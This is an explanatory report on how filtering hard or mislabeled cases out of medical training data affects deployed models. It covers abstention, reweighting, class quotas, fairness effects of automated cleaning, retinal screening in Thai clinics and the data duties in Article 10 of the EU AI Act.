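### What abstention can do by itself

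Abstention is older than this kind of filtering. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026) traces it to Chow's "reject option" of 1970. A model should abstain when doing so is expected to cause less harm than deciding. If a wrong decision does ten times as much harm as the delay and labour of having a doctor review the case, the model should abstain whenever its chance of being wrong is above 10%.

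This rule requires calibrated probabilities. It would have worked fairly well with the unfiltered referral model, whose confidence matched its accuracy on the requests it decided, but not with the filtered dengue model, whose predictions were wrong about a fifth of the time even at 94% confidence or higher.

Unlike filtering, abstention leaves every correct record in the training set. It can also reduce the number of patients whom the model wrongly sends home. Without filtering, the dengue model missed about 830 admissions when it decided every case and about 410 with a threshold of 82%. At that threshold, it passed about 3,500 of the 14,345 patients to doctors, including about 960 who needed a bed. During an epidemic, doctors may not have time to review all these patients properly.

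Valeriano and colleagues also tested abstention based on disagreement among ten small XGBoost models. On the COVID-19 data, with no filtering, a strict threshold produced decisions for only 38 of the 185 patients, all of them correct. A looser threshold produced 72 decisions, of which 61 were correct. With only 38 patients, the true error rate at the strict threshold could still be several percent, but the results show that abstention can find easier patients without deleting training data.

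A model can also make a confident prediction about a patient unlike any in its training data. The researchers say that their method mainly detects ambiguous patients, who could plausibly belong to either class, and that recognising new kinds of patient needs further work. *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* also warns that abstaining based on confidence has a disparate impact on small subgroups. In the dengue data, the unfiltered model with a 94% threshold abstained on 75% of the patients who did not need admission and 42% of those who did. The dengue paper does not break coverage down by age, sex or existing illness, so we can't tell which groups would most often wait for a doctor.

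### Using hard cases to redefine the task

The group had previously used hard cases, without deleting them, to examine how they defined a class. In *Improving models performance in a data-centric approach applied to the healthcare domain* (2024), Valeriano, Kiffer and Lorena looked at the hardest and easiest tenth of each class in the COVID-19 training data and suspected that their own definition of "severe" was making some patients hard to classify.

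The lengths of stay supported this. The easy patients in the non-severe class had mostly stayed fewer than 8 days, and the hard ones generally more than 10. In the severe class, the hard patients were concentrated around 15 days. Two people with almost the same illness could have opposite labels because one went home a couple of days earlier, perhaps for reasons that no admission blood test could predict. The labels were correct under the definition, so there was nothing to relabel, and deleting these patients would have hidden the problem.

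Patients who died were much easier to classify. The easiest tenth of the severe class included 29 deaths and the hardest tenth only one.

The researchers then tried cut-offs from 7 to 30 days, as well as a definition that counted only deaths as severe. Later cut-offs generally raised the AUC and the recall for both classes. Counting only deaths gave the best results on these measures but the lowest precision for severe cases. Valeriano and colleagues recommend that definition because missing a severe case is much worse than raising a false alarm.

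Precision would have fallen even if the models had distinguished the classes just as well, because a stricter definition makes severe cases rarer. For example, a model might have 70% recall and raise false alarms on 30% of the other patients. Its alarms would be right 70% of the time if half of all patients were severe cases, but only 21% of the time if a tenth were.

The higher AUC and recall were also measured on a different task. A model that predicts deaths may be more accurate than one that predicts long stays, but it doesn't identify which survivors will occupy a bed for three weeks. Whether the new definition is an improvement is for the hospital's doctors to judge, because it depends on how the hospital will use the prediction.

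In another 2024 paper, *Understanding the performance of machine learning models from data-to patient-level*, Valeriano, Matran-Fernandez and colleagues similarly warned that removing hard cases in healthcare can be risky even if it improves performance. They recommended that specialists decide whether to delete, correct or keep each case. For the 14-day problem, specialists could also have the model predict the length of stay in days. A patient who left on day 13 and one who left on day 15 would then have nearly the same target value instead of opposite labels.

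## When filtered training data stop resembling deployment

A filter that deletes hard records changes the mix of patients a model learns from, but not the mix who arrive at the hospital. The Brazilian COVID-19 study tested on unfiltered patients and counted severe cases separately, which showed how many severe cases the model missed because of filtering. Such errors are much harder to notice when they are confined to a small subgroup.

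### What weights can restore

Suppose the archive resembles next year's patients before anybody filters it. Call a combination of symptoms and true condition a type of patient. Type x makes up a share p(x) of future patients, and the model's error rate on that type is e(x). The error rate in use is then

R = Σ p(x) e(x)

Now suppose the filter keeps a patient of type x with probability k(x), and keeps a share K of the archive overall. Type x makes up q(x) = p(x) k(x) / K of the filtered data, so

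R = Σ q(x) w(x) e(x), where w(x) = K / k(x)

Developers can therefore train on the filtered records and still optimize for deployment data if they multiply each record's loss by the weight w(x). This is a model-centric correction for a data-centric step, because it changes the loss. Record types that lost many examples to filtering get large weights, and types that lost few get weights slightly below one.

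The repair fails when k(x) is zero. The filtered data then contain no record of that type, so there is nothing to multiply, and the true error rate has a part that the weighted sum leaves out:

R = (weighted sum over the kept types) + (sum of p(x) e(x) over the deleted types)

If the patient types deleted from the training data make up 2% of future patients, they can add anywhere from 0 to 2 percentage points to the model's overall error rate. Two models that agree on every kept patient can therefore differ in error rate by up to 2 percentage points in deployment, and no calculation on the kept records can reveal the difference.

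A model may still classify a deleted type of patient correctly if what it learned from other patients applies to that type. Testing on the kept records cannot show whether it does, and for Feldman's one-off patients it does not.

### A gain on paper

A hypothetical archive contains 10,000 critical patients, 500 of them atypical. The developers delete the hardest 10%, which removes 60% of the atypical patients.

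| Critical patients | Typical | Atypical | Atypical share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 9,500 | 500 | 5% |
| Deleted | 700 | 300 | 30% |
| After filtering | 8,800 | 200 | 2.2% |

Suppose recall rises from 90% to 91% on typical patients and falls from 60% to 40% on atypical ones. The results for the next 10,000 critical patients would be as follows.

| | Before filtering | After filtering |
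|---|---|---|
| Typical patients missed | 950 | 855 |
| Atypical patients missed | 200 | 300 |
| All patients missed | 1,150 | 1,155 |
| Overall recall | 88.5% | 88.5% |

Overall recall has hardly changed, although the model now misses 100 more atypical patients. If the developers filter the validation set in the same way, atypical patients make up 2.2% of it too, and the new model's recall there is 0.978 × 91% + 0.022 × 40% = 89.9%. This looks like a gain of 1.4 points over the old figure of 88.5%. Even if the developers scored both models on the filtered validation set, the new model would still look better, because the old model would get 89.3%.

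A real filtered validation set would probably overstate the new model's performance even more, because removing hard examples would also raise the measured recall within each group.

Weighting the remaining patients can partly correct this mismatch. The filter kept 40% of atypical patients and 92.6% of typical ones, or 90% of the critical class overall. Dividing the overall rate by each group's rate gives weights of 0.9 / 0.4 = 2.25 for atypical patients and 0.9 / 0.926 = 0.97 for typical ones. With these weights, atypical patients again count for 5% of the critical class.

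But the 200 who remain are the easier ones. Perhaps they had mild chest pain as well as nausea, while most of the deleted patients had only nausea and fatigue. The weights would then count each chest-pain patient more than twice, but the patients with only nausea and fatigue would still be missing. A filter with a fixed hardness cut-off deletes every patient above it, so k can be zero for the most unusual patients even when it averages 40% across their group.

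Random deletion within each group would avoid this problem, though it would still leave fewer patients. A recall near 40% or 60% has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points when measured on 500 patients and 3.5 points on 200. Large weights also increase the effect of any wrong labels the filter missed in the group.

### Pruning and the worst class

Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2024) measured this kind of damage for whole classes in *DRoP*, which tested several methods of pruning image collections and recorded accuracy on the worst class as well as the average. A method called Dynamic Uncertainty had arguably the best average accuracy for one network on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. But by the time it had cut the collection to a tenth of its size, it had deleted some classes entirely, so no weights could have restored them.

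Dynamic Uncertainty keeps the examples whose predicted probability fluctuates most during training. It tends to prune most heavily in the classes where a network trained on the full data does worst, so it is the closest match to a filter that removes hard cases. Most of the other methods pruned easy classes more heavily, because they are designed to save computation by discarding examples the network has already learned. Even these methods rarely improved performance on the worst class much, which Vysogorets and colleagues attribute to how they pick individual examples within a class.

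Their own method, DRoP, sets a quota for each class and then deletes at random within it. The share of class k that it keeps is

dₖ = d (1 − rₖ) / Z

where d is the share of the whole collection to keep, rₖ is a preliminary model's recall on class k, measured on held-out data, and Z is a constant that makes the total come out right. If a quota exceeds 100%, the method keeps the whole class and takes the rest from the others.

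Suppose a triage archive holds 10,000 visits, 600 of them by critical patients, and the preliminary model's recall is 60% on critical patients and 95% on those who can wait. The quotas for the two classes are then in the ratio 0.40 to 0.05, or eight to one. To halve the archive, DRoP would keep all 600 records from the rare, critical class and a random 4,400 of the 9,400 others.

The halved archive would be 12% critical instead of 6%, so the model would overstate risk. A patient with a true risk of 10% would get an estimate of about 19%. The hospital could correct this by recalibrating the model on unfiltered records.

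When Vysogorets and colleagues used DRoP to remove half of CIFAR-100's training data, accuracy on the worst class rose from 35.8% to 45.4%, while average accuracy fell by just under 6 points. CIFAR-100 has only 100 test photographs per class, so the gain amounts to about ten photographs and is less certain than it looks. But DRoP also improved worst-class accuracy, compared with training on the full data, for every other combination of network and image dataset they tried.

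Vysogorets and colleagues also compared DRoP with a model-centric alternative that keeps all the data and weights each class's loss by 1 − rₖ, the same quantity that sets DRoP's quotas. Weighting raised the worst class by 5.7 points, while deletion raised it by 9.6. Comparisons of a data change and a model change built on the same idea are rare, but this one covered only one weighting method, and they call their comparison with such methods limited.

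Reducing the error on the worst class often means accepting a higher average error. In a simple theoretical example, two equally common classes overlap and one is more spread out than the other. The boundary with the lowest average error misclassifies 4.8% of the compact class and 12.1% of the spread-out one. Removing half of the compact class's training examples moves the boundary until both errors are 9.1%, but the average error rises from about 8.5% to 9.1%. A hospital would accept the higher average error if the spread-out class were heart attacks, but not if it were sprained ankles.

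Class quotas do not protect a subgroup within a class, such as heart attack patients without chest pain, so developers need quotas by group. Vysogorets and colleagues tested these on a collection of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water and most landbirds against forest, so a network can score well by looking at the background. Quotas for each pairing of bird and background raised accuracy on the worst group about as much as more elaborate methods that used all the data. But group quotas require group labels. The bird collection records the background of every photograph, whereas a triage archive does not record which cases were atypical.

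### Cleaning and gaps between groups

A much larger experiment covers groups that an archive does record, such as men and women. In *Automated Data Cleaning Can Hurt Fairness in Machine Learning-based Decision Making*, Guha, Arif Khan and colleagues trained and evaluated 26,400 models on five datasets about income, credit and heart disease. They cleaned the data automatically and measured the gaps in recall and precision between a historically advantaged group and a disadvantaged one. The table shows the share of comparisons in which each repair made a significant difference, for groups defined by sex, race or age alone.

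| Repair | Accuracy: worse / better | Recall gap: wider / narrower | Precision gap: wider / narrower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill in missing values | 13 / 44% | 37 / 15% | 22 / 31% |
| Replace outlying values | 48 / 22% | 49 / 4% | 24 / 15% |
| Flip suspect labels | 24 / 62% | 5 / 81% | 48 / 33% |

Replacing outliers did the most harm. It lowered accuracy in nearly half of the comparisons and rarely narrowed the recall gap. The worst detection rule flagged any value far outside the middle half of its column, and Guha and colleagues suspect that it flagged many correct values. In triage, a heart rate of 170 is an outlier by most rules, but it may also be the best evidence in the record that the patient is critical. Replacing it with the average heart rate would remove that evidence while keeping the critical label.

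The results for relabelling were more encouraging. The researchers used confident learning to find suspected label errors and flipped those labels in the training data only. Accuracy on the untouched test labels usually rose, and the recall gap narrowed in 17 of 21 comparisons. There were few comparisons, and several shared a dataset, but the result favours relabelling, even when software does it. The study didn't test deleting hard cases, so it can't show how filtering would have compared.

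In the missing-value results, keeping incomplete records did not always protect disadvantaged groups. The uncleaned baseline deleted these records from the training data, so the table compares filling in missing values with filtering. Filling them in usually did not reduce accuracy and often improved it, but it widened the recall gap more than twice as often as it narrowed it. When Guha and colleagues instead compared people advantaged in two ways with people disadvantaged in two ways, such as white men and Black women, the recall gap narrowed slightly more often than it widened.

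A smaller gap in recall between groups also doesn't necessarily make a classifier safer. If recall falls from 90% to 80% for men and stays at 60% for women, the gap narrows, but the classifier misses a larger share of cases in men and the same share in women. A hospital should look at each group's recall separately.

Guha and colleagues built their experiment on the CleanML software and found a bug in it that sometimes attached results to the wrong cleaning method. The CleanML team has since addressed it, but the bug is a reason to treat the benchmark's original figures with some caution.

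Deleting incomplete records can remove a larger share of one group than of another. Figures in *The Impact of Data Preparation on the Fairness of Software Systems* (Valentim, Lourenço and Antunes, 2019) show that this step removed 9.2% of the women and 6.5% of the men from the training part of a US census dataset. Women's share of the training data fell only from 33.1% to 32.4%, which is probably too little to matter and far less than the loss of atypical patients in the example above. Unlike a hardness filter, which targets cases that are difficult for models to classify, a missing-value filter affects groups unevenly by accident.

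Valentim and colleagues also balanced the two income classes by randomly deleting records from the larger one. This sometimes made predictions less fair than leaving the classes unbalanced, so a developer who sets class quotas still has to check the subgroups.

### Protecting rare cases

The simplest safeguard is to filter within groups. If the developers in the example had separately deleted the hardest 10% of typical patients and the hardest 10% of atypical ones, they would have lost 50 atypical patients instead of 300. But those 50 would still be the most unusual in the archive.

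Developers who both filter and weight training data should set the weights last, because filtering changes the mix of records that the weights were based on. In *Data Cleaning for Accurate, Fair, and Robust Models*, Tae, Roh and colleagues (2019) added duplicates and deliberately misleading examples to census data. They then cleaned the data and weighted the records so that a model would predict high incomes at similar rates for men and women. The ratio of the two rates, where 1 is equal, was 0.38 when they weighted before cleaning and 0.68 when they weighted afterwards. Accuracy was 78% to 79% in both cases.

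Equal rates would be the wrong goal for triage, where one group may really be sicker than another. Whatever the target, the order of the steps matters because w(x) depends on which examples the filter kept.

Collecting more rare cases is the only remedy that adds information, but it is slow. If 6% of visits are critical and 5% of those are atypical, an atypical critical patient turns up about three times in every 1,000 visits. Replacing the 300 deleted patients would take about 100,000 visits. Having doctors read the 300 files and keep the correctly labeled ones would be much less work. Collecting new cases makes more sense for types of patients that the archive never contained, and other hospitals may already have some.

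Hospitals can also send unusual patients to a nurse or doctor instead of relying on the model, but these patients are hard to recognise. Filtering made the Brazilian models overconfident, so a confidence threshold lets too many errors through. Hospitals could instead train a second classifier to tell the deleted records from the kept ones, and refer any new patient who resembles the deleted group. This approach is untested and would miss patients whose recorded features are all ordinary.

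Developers should always keep the deleted records and test the final model on them separately. Some of these records are mislabeled, so the model's score will look worse than it should until a doctor has checked a sample. But the test estimates the part of the model's error that developers can't estimate by reweighting the kept records.

### Retinal screening in Thai clinics

Observing a system in clinics can reveal mismatches that nobody thought to include in a test set. For *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) observed and interviewed nurses who were using a Google system to screen people for diabetic retinopathy at 11 clinics in Thailand. Nurses had previously sent photographs of patients' eyes to a specialist and waited up to 10 weeks for a reading. The system could in principle give an answer within 10 minutes,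 and its accuracy in the laboratory was above 90%.

According to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab*, the model was trained on high-quality scans, and its designers had made it reject photographs below a certain standard. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the system rejected more than a fifth of the images. The clinics told those patients to see a specialist elsewhere on another day. Some nurses thought the rejected images showed no disease, and some spent time retaking or editing them.

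Rejection is a form of abstention and is much safer than guessing, but it can overload specialists where they are scarce. Thailand had about 4.5 million people with diabetes and 200 retinal specialists, and aimed to screen 60% of people with diabetes each year. If the system rejected a fifth of those screened, it would send 540,000 people a year to specialists, or 2,700 for each one, not counting those in whom it found disease.

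Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, reports that the team changed the procedure. Eye specialists began to review the rejected images together with the patient's medical records, so that only patients who needed a referral had to travel. The change did not alter the training data or the model.

The fieldwork cannot show how much of the problem came from the training data. A model trained on blurred and dark photographs might have read some of the rejected ones, but others probably did not show enough of the retina for anyone to read. To separate the two causes, the researchers would have had to run a second model, trained on clinic photographs, on the same patients. Google still drew a lesson from the fieldwork, advising in *5 myths about medical AI, debunked* that training data should reflect the variety found in real use, including variety in data quality.

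A laboratory test would not reveal this problem if its developers had removed the poor photographs. *Performance of a deep learning system for detection of referable diabetic retinopathy* (2022) evaluated a system on photographs from a Spanish hospital's routine screening. The hospital took 7,454 images of 3,270 patients, and the study used the 7,195 that were good enough to grade. This excluded just 3.5% of the images, but left out 81 patients altogether. In the Thai clinics, the same rule might have removed a fifth of the test set, and the reported accuracy would have described only the patients whose photographs came out well.

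A later Thai study, *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022), had better results under field conditions. It followed 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Among these patients, the system detected 91.4% of sight-threatening cases, compared with 84.8% for the regional specialists who read the same images. Both wrongly flagged about 5% of patients without sight-threatening disease.

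The study excluded patients whose eyes the clinic could not photograph, and specialists checked every image as a safety measure. Raumviboonsuk and colleagues report that the programme referred 31.5% of patients, a figure that combines referrals for disease, poor vision and ungradable images. A commentary on the study, *Artificial Intelligence Deployment Diabetic Retinopathy*, lists more objective decisions about which images are ungradable as a possible advantage that remains an open question. *AI From hype to real world clinical value* (2026) describes retinal screening as a success for medical AI and names payment, adoption and implementation as the main obstacles.

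### What developers report

*Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021) gives the most direct report of models failing in use because their training data were too clean. Developers had trained models to detect eye disease on images free of visual noise, because this improved the models' measured performance. Once deployed, the models failed when specks of dust appeared on the images. Dust had also misled the ophthalmologists in the retina study, who sometimes mistook it for disease. A model trained without dusty images labelled "healthy" has no examples from which to learn the difference.

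Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed 53 AI developers in India, the United States and four African countries who worked on problems such as cancer detection, landslides and suicide prevention. They asked about what they call data cascades, in which a problem with the data causes a chain of later failures. Of the developers, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45% had experienced two or more in a single project. The consequences included expensive rework, abandoned projects and harm to communities.

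The 92% does not mean that 92% of projects fail because of their data. The researchers found participants partly through professional networks and personal contacts, and asked them mainly about data. Similar interviews about badly chosen models might also have turned up a problem in nearly every career. The interviews also don't show how often the cause was excessive cleaning rather than careless collection or too little cleaning. They do show that the dust failure happened and how, which is valuable because a filtered test set would never have revealed it.

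### Missing pedestrians and rare events on the road

Driving data have both missing labels and rare events. In 2020 Brad Dwyer of the software company Roboflow hand-checked the 15,000 images in a public driving dataset from Udacity, an online school. He found problems in about a third of them, including hundreds of unlabeled pedestrians. A model trained on an image with an unlabeled pedestrian learns to treat that pedestrian as background.

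Adding the missing labels would fix the faulty images. Deleting those images would be quicker, but it would change the mix of streets the model learns from. Suppose a labeller has a 2% chance of missing each object, however crowded the street. An image with two objects then has a 4% chance of containing a mistake, and one with 30 objects has a 45% chance. Deleting every image with a mistake would remove almost half of the crowded streets but hardly any of the nearly empty ones.

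Dwyer's audit counts the missing labels but not their consequences. A student dataset is also a poor guide to what car companies use.

Crash investigations have the opposite limitation, because they trace a failure's consequences in detail but cover few cases. In 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Its design made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The safety driver was also not watching the road. Nobody has shown that filtered training data played any part in this crash, but it illustrates how dangerous a system can be when its developers leave out a type of case it will eventually meet on the road.

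### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

Article 10 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires training, validation and test data for high-risk systems to be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. High-risk systems include software for triaging emergency patients. The data must also suit the people and setting where the system will be used.

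The Act originally applied these duties from 2 August 2026 to the high-risk uses it lists, including emergency triage, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in products that already need outside safety approval, such as many medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so developers need to check which timetable is in force.

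Training data should be free of errors and representative, but these demands can conflict when developers filter. Deleting every flagged record lowers the share of wrong labels, but it can also remove correctly labelled atypical patients and so make the archive less representative. Correcting the flagged labels serves both demands because it keeps every patient in the archive.

Some records are harder to reconcile with both demands. A dark photograph from a Thai clinic accurately reflects what that clinic's camera produces, so a representative dataset should contain such images. But if nobody can grade the photograph, any label is partly a guess. Examining the patient in person could provide a reliable label, at extra cost. The Act qualifies both requirements and sets no numerical thresholds for either, so developers have to justify the balance they choose.

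Article 10 also requires developers to examine their data for biases that could affect health and safety and to identify gaps. A developer who filters could meet part of this duty by recording how many people the filter removed from each group and how the finished model performs on that group. Under strict conditions, the Act allows developers to use sensitive data such as ethnicity to detect and correct bias. This helps with groups that a hospital can name in advance. But most archives have no category for heart attack patients whose only symptoms are nausea and fatigue, so someone would have to read the deleted files to discover that the filter had removed them.
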